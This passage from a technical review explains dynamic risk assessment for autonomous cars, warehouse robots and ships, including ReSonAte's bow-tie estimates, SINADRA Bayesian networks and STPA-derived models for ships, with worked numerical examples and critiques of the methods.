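The diagram also loses information at the top event, where the two lines meet. Beyond that point, it doesn't show whether the obstruction is a pedestrian or a lorry, so emergency braking has the same probability of success for both, even though a pedestrian reflects radar much more weakly. Engineers could draw a separate bow-tie for each, since DASA allows several diagrams for one hazard.

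### Measuring the barriers in simulation

A collision in ordinary traffic may involve several threats at once, which makes it hard to tell how well one barrier works. Hartsell and colleagues therefore simulated one threat at a time. If the only possible obstruction is a slow or stopped vehicle, every top event means that the barrier against such vehicles has failed. They ran 300 scenes, each with one such vehicle, and varied the weather and camera faults.

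If a barrier fails k times in n attempts, they estimate its probability of failure as

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the observed counts. It keeps a small sample from producing a probability of exactly 0 or 1. For example, a barrier that never fails in 10 attempts gets a failure probability of 1/12, or about 8%. The rule also limits how low an estimate can go. The lowest possible estimate from 300 scenes is 0.33%, which would be far too high for a finished car, but this prototype's estimates were far above that.

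The success of the neural network depended on seven factors. Six were yes-or-no signals for blur and for occlusion, meaning a blocked view, in each of the three cameras. The blur detector measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, and the occlusion detector looks for large connected patches of black. The seventh factor was the numerical output of an out-of-distribution detector. The estimates for the six camera faults were:

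| Camera fault | Probability of success with the fault | Probability of success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Centre camera blurred | 0.351 | 0.417 |
| Left camera blurred | 0.378 | 0.409 |
| Right camera blurred | 0.270 | 0.443 |
| Centre camera occluded | 0.342 | 0.421 |
| Left camera occluded | 0.395 | 0.404 |
| Right camera occluded | 0.395 | 0.404 |

These figures fit Laplace's rule applied to 120 successes in the 300 scenes, with each kind of blur present in 72 scenes and each kind of occlusion in 74. The neural network therefore kept control in only 40% of the scenes. It succeeded in 19 of the 72 scenes with a blurred right camera, compared with 101 of the 228 without. This is the only one of the six differences that chance could not easily have produced. An occluded side camera made almost no difference. The table is a fair record of what happened in the simulations, but it is weak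 evidence about the effect of most of the faults.

### Combining the factors

Measuring every combination of seven factors would take far more scenes, so ReSonAte combines the separate estimates. For a barrier b and n factors, the formula is

$$P(b \mid s_1, \ldots, s_n) = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(b \mid s_i)}{P(b)^{\,n-1}}.$$

Each estimate in the product already includes the barrier's overall success rate P(b), so the product counts that rate n times. It should count it once, and the division removes the other n − 1. The formula printed in the ReSonAte paper has m + 1 factors, numbered from 0 to m, so the power should be m, but it is given as m − 1. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses the right power for the same car, with seven factors and six divisions by the overall rate of 0.4.

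In their version, the term for the out-of-distribution detector falls along a smooth curve as its score rises, from 0.57 at a score of 0 to 0.33 at a score of 20, the point at which the detector gives an alarm. Leaving out a constant for sensor failures, the formula gives these results:

| Condition of the images | Probability that the neural network succeeds |
|---|---|
| No camera fault, score of 0 | 72% |
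| Right camera blurred, score of 0 | 44% |
| No camera fault, score of 20 | 42% |
| Right camera blurred, score of 20 | 26% |

The formula assumes that the factors are independent of one another, both across all scenes and among the scenes in which the barrier succeeds. If they are not, the formula can give a probability above 100%. Suppose a better barrier succeeds 90% of the time overall and 97% of the time under each of three favourable conditions. With all three present, the formula gives 0.97³/0.9² = 1.13, or 113%. It is safer to apply the formula to failure as well and divide the result for success by the sum of the two, which gives 99.8% here. This problem did not arise for the simulated car because its success rates were so low.

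Rain, which adds noise to the simulated radar, was the main factor in whether emergency braking succeeded. The estimated probability of success was 0.833 in the driest fifth of the simulator's rain scale and about 0.7 in the next two fifths, but only 0.042 and 0.056 in the wettest two. Laplace's rule gives 0.042 when a barrier fails 22 times out of 22 and 0.056 when it fails 16 times out of 16, so the brake may never have prevented a collision in heavy rain. Rain usually affects real automotive radar less than it affects cameras, so the steep drop probably reflects the noise in this simulation more than the performance of radar on the road.

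With these figures, a car with clear images that meets a stopped vehicle in dry weather has a 28% chance of losing control and a 4.6% chance of hitting it. In the heaviest rain, with equally clear images, the chance of a collision would be 26%. A blurred right camera would raise it to 53%.

### Estimated and observed collisions

Hartsell and colleagues tested ReSonAte in 46 validation scenes with varying cloud, rain and standing water. They also brightened, blurred or partly blacked out some of the images. For six of the scenes, ordered from mild to severe conditions, they averaged the results of 20 one-minute runs:

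| Scene | Estimated collisions per minute | Observed collisions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 1.67 |

The estimates rise with the observed rates, and with only 20 runs per scene chance could account for every difference between the columns.

A larger comparison used 608 outcomes, each from one simulated run. The average was 0.829 collisions per minute, or one every 72 seconds. Hartsell and colleagues compared ReSonAte's changing rate with a fixed rate equal to this average, using the log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the observed outcomes. ReSonAte scored −709.8 and the fixed rate scored −740.7, where higher is better. The difference of 30.9 is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, although the paper calls it the likelihood ratio. The ratio is e^30.9, or about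 26 trillion.

That enormous number comes from multiplying a small advantage 608 times. ReSonAte gave the outcome of a typical run about 1.05 times the probability that the fixed rate gave it. The comparison favours the fixed rate in one respect, because that rate is the average of 0.829, which nobody could have known before the runs. But a single rate for all weather is easy to beat. A table with one average for each level of rain might have achieved much of the same improvement, so comparing ReSonAte with such a table would have been a better test of whether the bow-tie is worth the effort.

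Above an estimate of about one collision per minute, ReSonAte overestimated. A straight line through the grouped data suggests that an estimate of 3 corresponded to about 1.8 observed collisions. The paper says less about the other end. Its line for estimates up to 1 is

$$\text{observed} = 0.848 \times \text{estimated} + 0.159,$$

so an estimate of 0.1 would correspond to about 0.24 observed collisions. The line may not hold so close to zero, since the average run was far more dangerous than that. But an underestimate there would be the more serious error, because a low estimate is what allows the car to carry on.

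A few hundred runs are enough to test a risk estimate when the car crashes every 72 seconds. In a mature system, most collisions would come from rare combinations of faults and weather, which random scenes would seldom contain. Hartsell and colleagues suggested a guided search for scenes that contain these combinations, and Ramakrishna and colleagues later developed it.

### The cost of the inputs

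The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs were much slower. The neural network alone needed 24 milliseconds per cycle, and adding the monitors raised this to 217 milliseconds, mostly because of the out-of-distribution detector. Graphics memory use rose from 47% to 87%. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 30 centimetres in the shorter cycle and 3 metres in the longer one. Engineers could run the detector in parallel or less often, but the risk estimate would then rely on older information.

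ReSonAte also averaged its last 20 estimates to smooth out jumps. On a car with one estimate per 0.218-second cycle, 20 estimates would cover more than four seconds, so the average could take a few seconds to reflect a sudden change in risk. In one run, Hartsell and colleagues brightened the images after 27 seconds and the car collided 11 seconds later, so a warning delayed by a few seconds could still have left time to stop. With the same delay, a warning would come too late if a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van.

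The simulator also gave ReSonAte the exact rainfall intensity. A real car would have to estimate it from a rain sensor, its cameras or a weather service, any of which could be wrong.

### An underwater vehicle with a weak thruster

The second test vehicle was a simulated BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle with six thrusters that follows a pipeline and uses sonar to avoid obstacles. In its bow-tie diagram, the threat is an obstacle less than 30 m away and the top event is an obstacle less than 5 m away. Hartsell and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 350 simulations in which they varied the obstacle's size, the distance at which it appeared and the efficiency of one thruster.

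In the reported run, the thruster's efficiency fell to 60% after 45 seconds, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. Another part of the vehicle's software then redistributed the work among the thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15. A separate neural network that detects weak thrusters triggered this redistribution, while ReSonAte only estimated the risk.

This result is preliminary. The model calculated the fall from 0.25 to 0.15, and one run cannot show that redistributing the thrust prevented any collisions. Hartsell and colleagues were still checking the estimates against more runs when they published.

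The project's web page, Vanderbilt University's *Dynamic Assurance*, lists only the two simulations as demonstrations. A later Vanderbilt dissertation, *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, adds a component that chooses a control action to reduce the estimated risk. The dissertation's tests use the CARLA car and a small remote-controlled car.

### When barriers fail together

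ReSonAte multiplies the failure probabilities of successive barriers, which is correct only if the barriers fail independently once the state is known. In a related check, DASA asks engineers whether a control depends on the thing that has gone wrong. For example, a system that needs engine power cannot protect against engine failure. Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte (2013), in *Dynamic safety analysis of process systems by mapping bow-tie into Bayesian network*, note that dependence among safety barriers is common and that a bow-tie cannot represent it.

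Heavy rain is a shared cause for a car because it can degrade both the camera and the radar. In this invented example, it rains heavily in one encounter in ten, and the barriers are independent given the weather.

| | No heavy rain | Heavy rain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based controller fails | 5% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Emergency braking would fail | 2% | 40% | 5.8% |
| Both fail | 0.1% | 20% | 2.1% |

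Multiplying the two averages gives 9.5% × 5.8% = 0.55%, about a quarter of the true average of 2.1%. The product is too low because both barriers are weak at once in the rain, when most of the collisions happen.

If the car detects the rain, it can use the middle column and get the correct 20%. Multiplying is correct once the weather is known, because rain was the only link between the barriers. If the car cannot detect the rain and multiplies the averages, it will underestimate the danger in rain by a factor of 36.

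ReSonAte's way of measuring recovery barriers helps a little, because it counts collisions per top event and so measures emergency braking only in cases where the controller has already failed. In the invented example, braking fails in 22% of those cases, not 5.8%, and multiplying 9.5% by 22% gives the correct average. But this works only if the simulated weather resembles the weather on the road. Hartsell and colleagues drew rain levels at random from the simulator's full range, which would represent a very wet climate.

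When the state is uncertain, ReSonAte's equations make the same error as multiplying 9.5% by 5.8%. For a consequence such as a collision, the published formula averages the top-event rate over the possible states, averages the recovery barrier's probability of failure separately, and multiplies the two averages. Calculating the whole chain for each possible state before averaging avoids this error. It did not affect the car in the experiments because ReSonAte treated the car's state as known.

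Rain could still have made the estimate too low. The function for emergency braking includes rain directly, but the function for the neural network includes it only through blur, occlusion and the out-of-distribution score. Hartsell and colleagues trained the out-of-distribution detector on both clear and rainy images, so it may not have flagged rainy images as unusual even if the neural network drove worse in rain. Adding rain to the neural network's function would solve this, but the same fix isn't possible for a cause that nobody measures, such as a film of road salt over both the cameras and the radar.

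A Bayesian network can include an unmeasured cause as a hidden node with arrows to both barriers. When the first barrier fails, the network updates the probability of that cause. In the invented example, a controller failure raises the probability of heavy rain from 10% to 53% and the probability that emergency braking will fail from 5.8% to 22%. The car could then start braking harder or earlier, without a rain sensor. The engineers still have to think of the cause and estimate how strongly it affects each barrier.

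Khakzad and colleagues show how to convert a bow-tie into such a network, using an accident from US Chemical Safety Board files. Hermann and Lampesberger (2026), in *Hagenberg Risk Management Process (Part 3)*, describe software that does the conversion and then generates questionnaires in which experts estimate the probabilities, so that engineers can see where the experts disagree. The software also adds a "safe" outcome, because a bow-tie shows only what follows a loss of control and a monitored system works normally most of the time. This addition is less necessary in ReSonAte, where the probability of no collision is exp(−λt). Hermann and Lampesberger illustrate their method with a gateway for instant bank payments but do not test it statistically.

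## Road traffic and warehouses: predicting what others will do

ReSonAte takes the rate of threats as an input and does not predict whether the particular vehicle ahead is about to brake. SINADRA (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment), a framework from Fraunhofer IESE, uses a Bayesian network to make such predictions.

*SINADRA* (Reich and Trapp, 2020) starts from the drawbacks of worst-case design. A vehicle can avoid some of them by extrapolating from how other road users are moving now, but then it detects a change only after the change has begun.

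An invented example shows both problems. A van follows a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 35 m behind it. The van's planning software limits braking to 5 m/s² and starts braking half a second after the car does. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within 56 m, while the van needs 105 m. A worst-case rule would therefore keep the van 49 m behind the car at all times, even on an otherwise empty road in good weather.

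Time to collision, a common measure based on current motion, is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. While the car and the van behind it both travel at 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite. If the car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the van keeps its speed, the time to collision is down to two seconds 1.6 seconds later. By then the van would hit the car even if it could brake just as hard.

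SINADRA looks for the causes of a change in behaviour before the change happens. For example, if another vehicle is about to join from a slip road, the driver ahead already has a reason to brake, even though the brake lights are not yet on.

### From a slip road to a collision risk

Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, divide situation-aware dynamic risk assessment (SINADRA) into four steps. The software recognises the class of situation, infers what another road user intends to do, generates a distribution of possible trajectories and computes the risk. An earlier method from the same institute rated collisions by their severity and by how well the vehicle could still avoid them, but used the same measures in every situation. According to Schneider and colleagues, SINADRA also takes into account road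 structure, lighting and weather, traffic rules, and interactions between road users.

The van first has to recognise that it is following a car past a motorway entrance. The situation determines which influence factors matter, such as a vehicle on the slip road here or a pedestrian crossing in a town.

In the second step, the Bayesian network estimates the driver's intention. Suppose a vehicle is joining in 10% of such situations. The van's detector reports 90% of joining vehicles and gives a false report in 5% of the situations where no vehicle is joining. After a report, the probability that a vehicle is joining is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or 67%. In the intention node's table, the driver ahead brakes gently with probability 0.3 and hard with probability 0.05 if a vehicle is joining. Otherwise, these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.002.

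In the third step, the software turns each intention into movements. Gentle braking means about 2 m/s². Hard braking means 4, 6 or 8 m/s², with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. In the fourth step, the software compares each movement with what the van can do. At a gap of 35 m, only braking at 8 m/s² leads to a collision, so the probability of a collision is a quarter of the probability of hard braking.

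| Estimate | Detector reports nothing | Detector reports a joining vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle is joining | 1.2% | 67% |
| The car ahead keeps its speed | 97.4% | 75.9% |
| It brakes gently | 2.3% | 20.7% |
| It brakes hard | 0.26% | 3.4% |
| The van hits it | 0.06% | 0.85% |

The report raises the estimated probability of a collision by a factor of about 13, even though the car ahead has not yet slowed down. This gives the van time to drop back.

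Dropping back also makes a collision less severe. In the worst case at 35 m, the van hits the stationary car at 42 km/h. At 45 m it would still hit the car, with the same probability of 0.85%, but at only 22 km/h. A monitor that computed only the likelihood of a collision would show no benefit from the extra 10 m.

### Building the network for one kind of road

The numbers in such a table depend on where people drive. Reich and Trapp therefore outline a process for deriving and justifying a separate Bayesian network for each operational design domain. Engineers have to decide which features of a situation the vehicle should observe, which assumptions to use to predict how those features will change, and how to rate the predicted outcome. Schneider and colleagues point out that each of these choices needs its own engineering work before deployment.

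In a master's thesis, Wellstein built a network for predicting lane changes from highD, a set of vehicle tracks from drone footage of German motorways. Its probabilities would predict lane changes poorly at a city roundabout, where drivers change lanes for other reasons.

To justify a network, engineers need to show why it includes each influence factor. In later work on warehouses, the SINADRA team linked the model that runs on the machine to the safety analysis it came from. A reviewer can then look for hazards that no node represents, which is more useful than debating whether a given probability should be 0.05 or 0.06. Schneider and colleagues describe only first steps towards connecting the network to a formal model of the operational design domain, so a vehicle might apply probabilities from one kind of road to another without detecting the mismatch.

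### Putting the prediction into a controller

Reich and colleagues released SINADRA as open-source Python software and used it in the CARLA simulator to estimate the risk that a vehicle ahead would brake. They present this as a usage example, and it shows that the four steps work together but is weak evidence that the probabilities are right.

*Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) goes further and connects the prediction to the controls. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short series of commands, carries out the first and then plans again. A SINADRA network classifies the likely behaviour of a nearby road user, and the controller has to respect a chance constraint such as

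$$\Pr(\text{gap} \geq \text{required gap}) \geq 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where ε is the probability of a violation that the designers accept. If a violation occurs anyway, an emergency braking assistant takes over. The combination drove less conservatively than the alternative without adding safety violations.

In the van example, suppose ε is 0.5%. With no report of a joining vehicle, hard braking has a probability of only 0.26%, so the controller may ignore it. After a report, even the strongest braking has a probability of 0.85%, so the controller has to keep the full 49 m. Without a report, however, a controller that allows only for gentle braking could satisfy the constraint with a gap of less than a metre, which is too small. A practical controller therefore also needs a minimum gap that does not depend on the probabilities.

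The 2023 work lets the manufacturer, or possibly the customer through a safe interface, choose the probability that the emergency brake intervenes. Designers can also use this setting to check the predictions. If the brake intervenes in 3% of situations when they allowed 0.5%, the predictions are wrong, and the designers can find out from hard stops instead of crashes.

### When an emergency brake is enough

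The main objection to SINADRA is that it replaces a cautious assumption with a probability that may be wrong. If drivers near slip roads brake hard five times as often as the table implies, the van will follow too closely every day and nothing on board will detect the error. *Taxonomy of Safe Uncertainty Handling in the Context of Dynamic Risk Management*, a 2024 Fraunhofer paper, treats this as a general tension between making an autonomous system useful and keeping it safe.

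The structure of the network can be wrong as well. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) assesses risk with a simple Bayesian network that combines the rate of a scenario, the probability of a hazardous behaviour in it and the probability of a collision. It warns that the result can be inaccurate when several nodes depend on a common variable, the same problem that heavy rain can cause in a bow-tie. For example, low sun might hide the joining vehicle from the van's camera and also make the driver ahead notice that vehicle late and brake hard. The network would then give its lowest estimate of risk when hard braking was most likely.

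Schneider and colleagues at Fraunhofer concede that nobody yet knows whether safety measures for AI-based risk models can be as effective as those for conventional software. Their layered design relies for safety on a simple last layer, here an emergency brake, rather than on the prediction.

How much this helps the van depends on its brakes. Suppose 5 m/s² is only the planner's limit and the emergency brake can reach 8 m/s². The van then brakes as hard as the car, and the gap shrinks only by the 15 m the van covers in the half second before it reacts. With a 35 m gap, the emergency brake prevents the collision however wrong the network was, though the passengers experience a hard stop. If a heavy load limits the van to 5 m/s², the emergency brake adds nothing, and the van hits the car at 42 km/h. In that case, only the 49 m gap that the prediction was meant to make unnecessary guarantees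 that the van avoids a collision.

So the reply holds as long as the vehicle keeps enough distance for its emergency brake to stop it in time. Within that limit, a risk model can determine how early and how gently the vehicle slows down. If the model is allowed to reduce the distance below that limit, safety again depends on its probabilities.

The brake also has to be independent of the model. A brake that uses the same camera may miss the same vehicle, and one that activates only when the time to collision falls to two seconds will react too late. Schneider and colleagues suggest using the risk estimate to adjust the parameters of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a widely used set of rules for safe distances. This may reduce needless caution, but if those rules are the last layer of protection, that layer then depends on the model it is supposed to back up.

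Even strong braking cannot prevent a collision if an obstacle appears too close ahead. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (Wolf, 2024) describes a car that follows another at an RSS-compliant distance. The leading car swerves at the last moment to avoid a broken-down lorry, and the car behind is then too close to the lorry to stop in time. If the car ahead of the van swerved 20 m short of the lorry, the van would have about 60 m left, allowing 5 m for the length of the car. The van would need 71 m to stop even with its strongest braking, so it would hit the lorry at roughly 48 km/h.

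This case also counts against the objection, because the fixed rule failed too. RSS assumes that the car ahead will brake within certain limits, and doesn't allow for it disappearing and revealing something stationary. A worst-case rule covers only the cases its designers considered. A network that included hazard lights, a queue warning or cars changing lanes further ahead might have slowed the van in time.

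Braking can be the wrong response. In Wolf's second example, an off-road vehicle climbing a slope detects an obstacle and slows down. It loses traction, starts to slide and may roll over. Wolf suggests that a light collision may be better in this case, as expert drivers sometimes judge, but an emergency brake that always stops the vehicle rules out that option.

### Robots and people in a warehouse

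The conditions for the reply are easier to meet in a warehouse, where robots move slowly, the layout is known, and stopping is usually safe. *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (Reich, Gerber and colleagues, 2022) describes work with the Japanese company Hitachi on mobile robots that share floor space with people. Existing safety concepts either keep robots and people apart or stop a robot if its planned path overlaps the risk area drawn around any worker.

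The size of the area is based on a worst-case assumption. If a robot takes one second to stop and a person can walk at 1.6 m/s, the rule treats everything within 1.6 m of the person as dangerous. A robot passing a metre to the side of someone walking the same way therefore has to stop, although that person is unlikely to step sideways into its path.

The replacement estimates how likely the person is to do so. According to Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023), the estimate can draw on the worker's current task or on how people have moved at that spot before. Someone collecting goods from the left-hand shelf has little reason to turn right. The robot combines this estimate with a conditional safety certificate, a set of rules that states what the robot can guarantee under present conditions. Engineers approve these rules in advance. If a sensor fails, for example, the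 robot may be able to guarantee a safe stop only at a lower speed.

Fraunhofer IESE predicts that robots will spend 20% less time moving in encounters where people and robots move in similar directions. Their average speed would rise by 25%, but only in those encounters. If such encounters made up a third of a robot's working time, its total time would fall by about 7%. The prediction comes from a simulated evaluation of efficiency and does not establish how often the faster robots would hit someone.

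In the 2023 release, project leader Rasmus Adler said that the approach worked very well in simple environments such as warehouses and that Hitachi planned to use it in its driverless forklifts. The team was still adapting the method to complex traffic, in a project due to end in June 2024. Starting with warehouses makes sense because their operators know what each worker is supposed to be doing, which makes workers' movements easier to predict than those of strangers on the road.

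In a separate simulation for Hitachi, the sister institute Fraunhofer IKS achieved a larger gain without predicting anyone's intentions. Sensors in the building monitored a blind corner and acted as a kind of traffic light for automated forklifts. A forklift could cross quickly if nobody was near, and otherwise it slowed down or stopped. The institute's *Infrastructure sensors for safe, automated forklifts* reports that the forklifts crossed in 30% less time on average and avoided all collisions.

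The virtual workers followed scripted paths, and the researchers could set them to give way or to ignore the forklifts. Fraunhofer IKS's *How robots in warehouses operate safely and efficiently* also warns that relying on outside sensors introduces new hazards. A forklift that speeds up because the corner seems empty could cause an accident if the sensor has failed. Still, detecting a person behind a shelf is easier to verify than estimating whether that person will step out, so building operators should probably install a sensor first if they can.

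Other groups are also trying to replace fixed zones. Saffre, Hildmann and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic and probabilistic safety zones for autonomous mobile robots operating near humans*, expect static zones to become more wasteful as autonomous machines multiply and fewer people work among them. Fraunhofer IESE and RRLab, a robotics laboratory in Kaiserslautern, are working on a harder setting, an autonomous shuttle bus among pedestrians. RRLab's *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones* describes plans to test the predictions in simulation and on a real bus.

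### Adding the danger of the road itself

SINADRA's influence factors mostly concern what a vehicle can observe around it. Katrakazas, Quddus and Chen (2019), in *A new integrated collision risk assessment methodology for autonomous vehicles*, add information from the road authority. Traffic engineers can estimate from average speeds and flows whether a stretch of road is currently prone to collisions. The vehicle receives this estimate as partial evidence of how likely nearby vehicles are to behave dangerously.

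The dynamic Bayesian network has four layers. The top layer classifies a road segment of 300 to 500 m as safe or collision-prone. The second describes whether each nearby vehicle is driving safely or dangerously, given that classification and how all the vehicles were moving a moment earlier. The third contains the vehicles' true positions, headings and speeds, and the fourth contains the sensor readings.

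The probability of dangerous driving comes from a formula, not from a table fitted to accidents:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) = \frac{\sum f_K + \sum f_{CRV} + \sum f_{CRN}}{3N}.$$

Here N is the number of vehicles that the car can sense. The first term is 1 for a vehicle whose time to collision is below a critical value, and the second is 1 if there was a dangerous vehicle at the previous step. The third depends on the road-level classifier's output and its test performance. One classifier had an accuracy of 77.56% and detected 77.14% of the dangerous traffic conditions. If it classifies the traffic as dangerous, the third term is the average of the two figures, 0.77. If it classifies the traffic as safe while a neighbour is driving dangerously, the term is 0.23, the share of dangerous conditions that the classifier misses.

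With a single dangerous vehicle nearby, the formula gives (1 + 1 + 0.77)/3 = 92% on a collision-prone road and 74% on a safe one. Katrakazas and colleagues found that the hint helped the car identify a dangerous vehicle sooner when traffic was collision-prone, but delayed identification when the classifier reported safe traffic. In the latter case, they advise giving more weight to the vehicle's own sensors.

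They report that the hint improved the model's assessment of danger by up to 9% in collision-prone conditions. This figure does not measure how many collisions were avoided. In their artificial scenarios, they assumed a neighbour was dangerous and calculated how strongly the model would react.

The data behind the classifiers are more substantial. One set came from a simulation of 4.5 km of the M62 motorway in England, with 7,800 conflicts and 23,400 cases of normal traffic. A conflict was a near miss in which two vehicles came within 1.3 seconds of colliding. The other covered two main roads in Athens, with 472 real collisions and 917 cases without one. An instrumented car also recorded about an hour of driving on the M1. But the simulated traffic contained no automated vehicles, and the network did not control any of the vehicles.

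Using 0.77 as a probability is also doubtful. It is the classifier's accuracy on test data in which a quarter of the cases were conflicts. If only one 30-second interval in a hundred were dangerous, about 3% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. Because the formula divides by the number of vehicles nearby, one car that brakes dangerously also adds less to the result in dense traffic than on an empty road. The output is better understood as a score for comparing situations than as a calibrated probability.

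### Cut-ins and later work

Talluri, Madsen and Weidl (2025), in *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, compare a probabilistic model with fixed rules more directly. They simulated cut-ins, in which a slower vehicle moves into the lane just ahead of an automated car. They started with a model of a careful human driver and added a Bayesian network that recognises the lane change earlier. The simulator, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, already contained the careful-driver model and three others. The table gives the share of simulated cut-ins that ended in a crash.

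| Model | 10 to 60 km/h | 70 to 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| Fuzzy safety model | 5.7% | 11.8% |
| Dynamic Bayesian network | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Model from UN Regulation 157 | 14.1% | 20.4% |
| Careful human driver | 23.4% | 25.3% |

The network greatly improved the model it was built on. Compared with RSS, it had 1.4 fewer crashes per 100 cut-ins at high speed and 1.3 more at low speed, so neither approach was better overall. Some scenarios are extreme, such as a car at 110 km/h meeting a vehicle that cuts in at 10 km/h, so the crash rates do not represent ordinary roads. Talluri and colleagues also report that the smallest time to collision improved, but their table lists shorter times for the Bayesian network than for the human-driver model, which would be worse.

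Their network detects a lane change from the other vehicle's sideways speed and its lateral distance from the automated car. The speed term reaches one half at about 0.3 m/s, by which point the vehicle has already begun to move across. The network warns earlier than the original model, by at least 1.5 seconds according to Talluri and colleagues. Unlike SINADRA, it does not use causes that precede the movement, such as a slow lorry ahead of the other vehicle. A network could combine the two kinds of evidence, since the lorry makes a lane change more likely and the sideways drift then confirms it.

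In *Shifting Risk Assessment from Design Time to Runtime for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Haupt (2025) also assesses risk on the road, but with rules instead of a Bayesian network. Engineers extend the usual hazard analysis to include other road users and store the results as an ontology, a formal description of objects and their relations. The car then applies safety rules to the objects around it. Haupt demonstrated the method for a highway pilot in simulated motorway scenarios. A reviewer can check each rule separately without asking where a probability came from, but the engineers must decide in advance how the car should treat a report that has a 67% chance of being true.

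## Ships and underwater vehicles: letting estimated risk guide control decisions

A car can usually respond to an unacceptable risk by braking, but a ship takes much longer to stop and may drift aground if it shuts down its engines near a coast. A vehicle under sea ice cannot surface. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) therefore use risk estimates throughout a voyage to choose the route, speed and machinery settings, so that the vessel seldom needs an emergency response. NTNU's *ORCAS* describes one such project with the equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime and DNV, which sets technical standards for ships.

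The work starts with a hazard analysis called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) and turns the result into a Bayesian network. According to *A systematic review of human-AI interaction in autonomous ship systems*, STPA and Bayesian networks are the most common risk assessment tools in the risk-based design of autonomous ships.

### Tracing a collision to its causes

The engineer Nancy Leveson proposed STPA, which treats accidents as failures of control. It therefore also covers accidents in which every component works as designed, as in the Cruise robotaxi's pull-over. *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* (Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, 2020) applies STPA to an unmanned ship with a supervisor on shore.

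The analysis begins with a loss, STPA's term for a mishap, which here is a collision with an obstacle. The hazard is that the ship does not keep a safe distance, and the matching safety constraint is that an area around the ship must stay free of obstacles.

The analysts then draw the system as a hierarchy of controllers. The supervisor plans the voyage, a guidance system on board adapts the planned trajectory, and lower-level software runs the engines and steering. The analysts list the information each controller needs, which for the guidance system includes the type, position and intentions of nearby obstacles.

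An unsafe control action is a command, or the lack of one, that can lead to the hazard. STPA looks for commands that are missing, harmful, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. Utne and colleagues find four unsafe actions in the guidance system's task of updating the trajectory:

- it issues a trajectory that would bring an obstacle inside the safe area;
- it issues a safe trajectory that the ship fails to follow;
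- it issues no new trajectory when an obstacle requires one;
- it issues the new trajectory too late.

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about. For a trajectory that leads too close to an obstacle, Utne and colleagues describe seven scenarios:

| Scenario | Some of its causes |
|---|---|
| Another vessel behaves unexpectedly | Dense or disorganised traffic, unclear signals |
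| The ship is wrong about its own position | Unreliable navigation sensors, rough weather |
| The ship is wrong about an obstacle's position or speed | Poor visibility, unreliable tracking |
| The ship mistakes one kind of obstacle for another | Poor visibility, an unusual obstacle |
| The ship overlooks one of several obstacles | Dense traffic, high speed |
| No safe route is left | Narrow waters, dense traffic, bad weather |
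| The ship cannot turn as sharply as the trajectory requires | High speed, rough weather |

### From the analysis to a network

This table contains most of a Bayesian network. The hazard becomes the final node, with the unsafe action as its parent. Each scenario becomes a node for the function that fails in it, such as "prediction of obstacle intention", which can be correct, imprecise or incorrect. The causes become 17 input nodes, and arrows run from causes to scenarios to the unsafe action.

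The analysts still have to think about each arrow. If the ship misclassifies an iceberg as a cargo ship, it may wrongly predict that the iceberg will give way. Utne and colleagues therefore draw the arrow from "obstacle classification" to "prediction of obstacle intention" instead of directly to the unsafe action. Traffic density has arrows to three scenario nodes, so the network can represent several things going wrong together in a crowded strait.

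Each input node also needs a source of data. The ship can estimate traffic density by counting nearby vessels, and it can measure its own speed directly. The reliability of its position estimate is harder to assess. Engineers could enter a fixed value based on the quality of the equipment, or the software could monitor noise and outliers in each sensor's signal. Only monitoring would respond to a loss of satellite signals during the voyage, but it requires a larger model. Some factors, such as the technical condition of another vessel, have no obvious sensor, so the ship would have to rely on records or an average. *Development of risk indicators for losing navigational control of autonomous ships* (2022) uses a Bayesian network to identify which indicators are worth monitoring.

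The network estimates the probability of a hazard rather than of a collision, and it covers only one of the four unsafe actions. Utne and colleagues left the probability tables empty and did not validate the model, so their case study shows one way to derive a network's structure but does not establish that the network's estimates would be accurate.

### Where the probabilities come from

Autonomous ships have had too few accidents to fill in such tables. Expert judgement is one substitute. *Predicting risk in missions under sea ice with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* starts from experts' estimates of the probability of losing a vehicle. These estimates are sensitive to the type of ice, so the paper's Bayesian network adjusts them for ice thickness and concentration, and for the support ship's ability to break ice.

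Experts can also share blind spots, and a single team's opinion is weak evidence. Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, set the numbers in their network themselves. They suggest improving on this with the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

Simulation, which Hartsell and colleagues used for the BlueROV2, is another source of probabilities. It can supply thousands of cases, but the accuracy of the probabilities depends on how realistically the simulator models weather, sensors and traffic.

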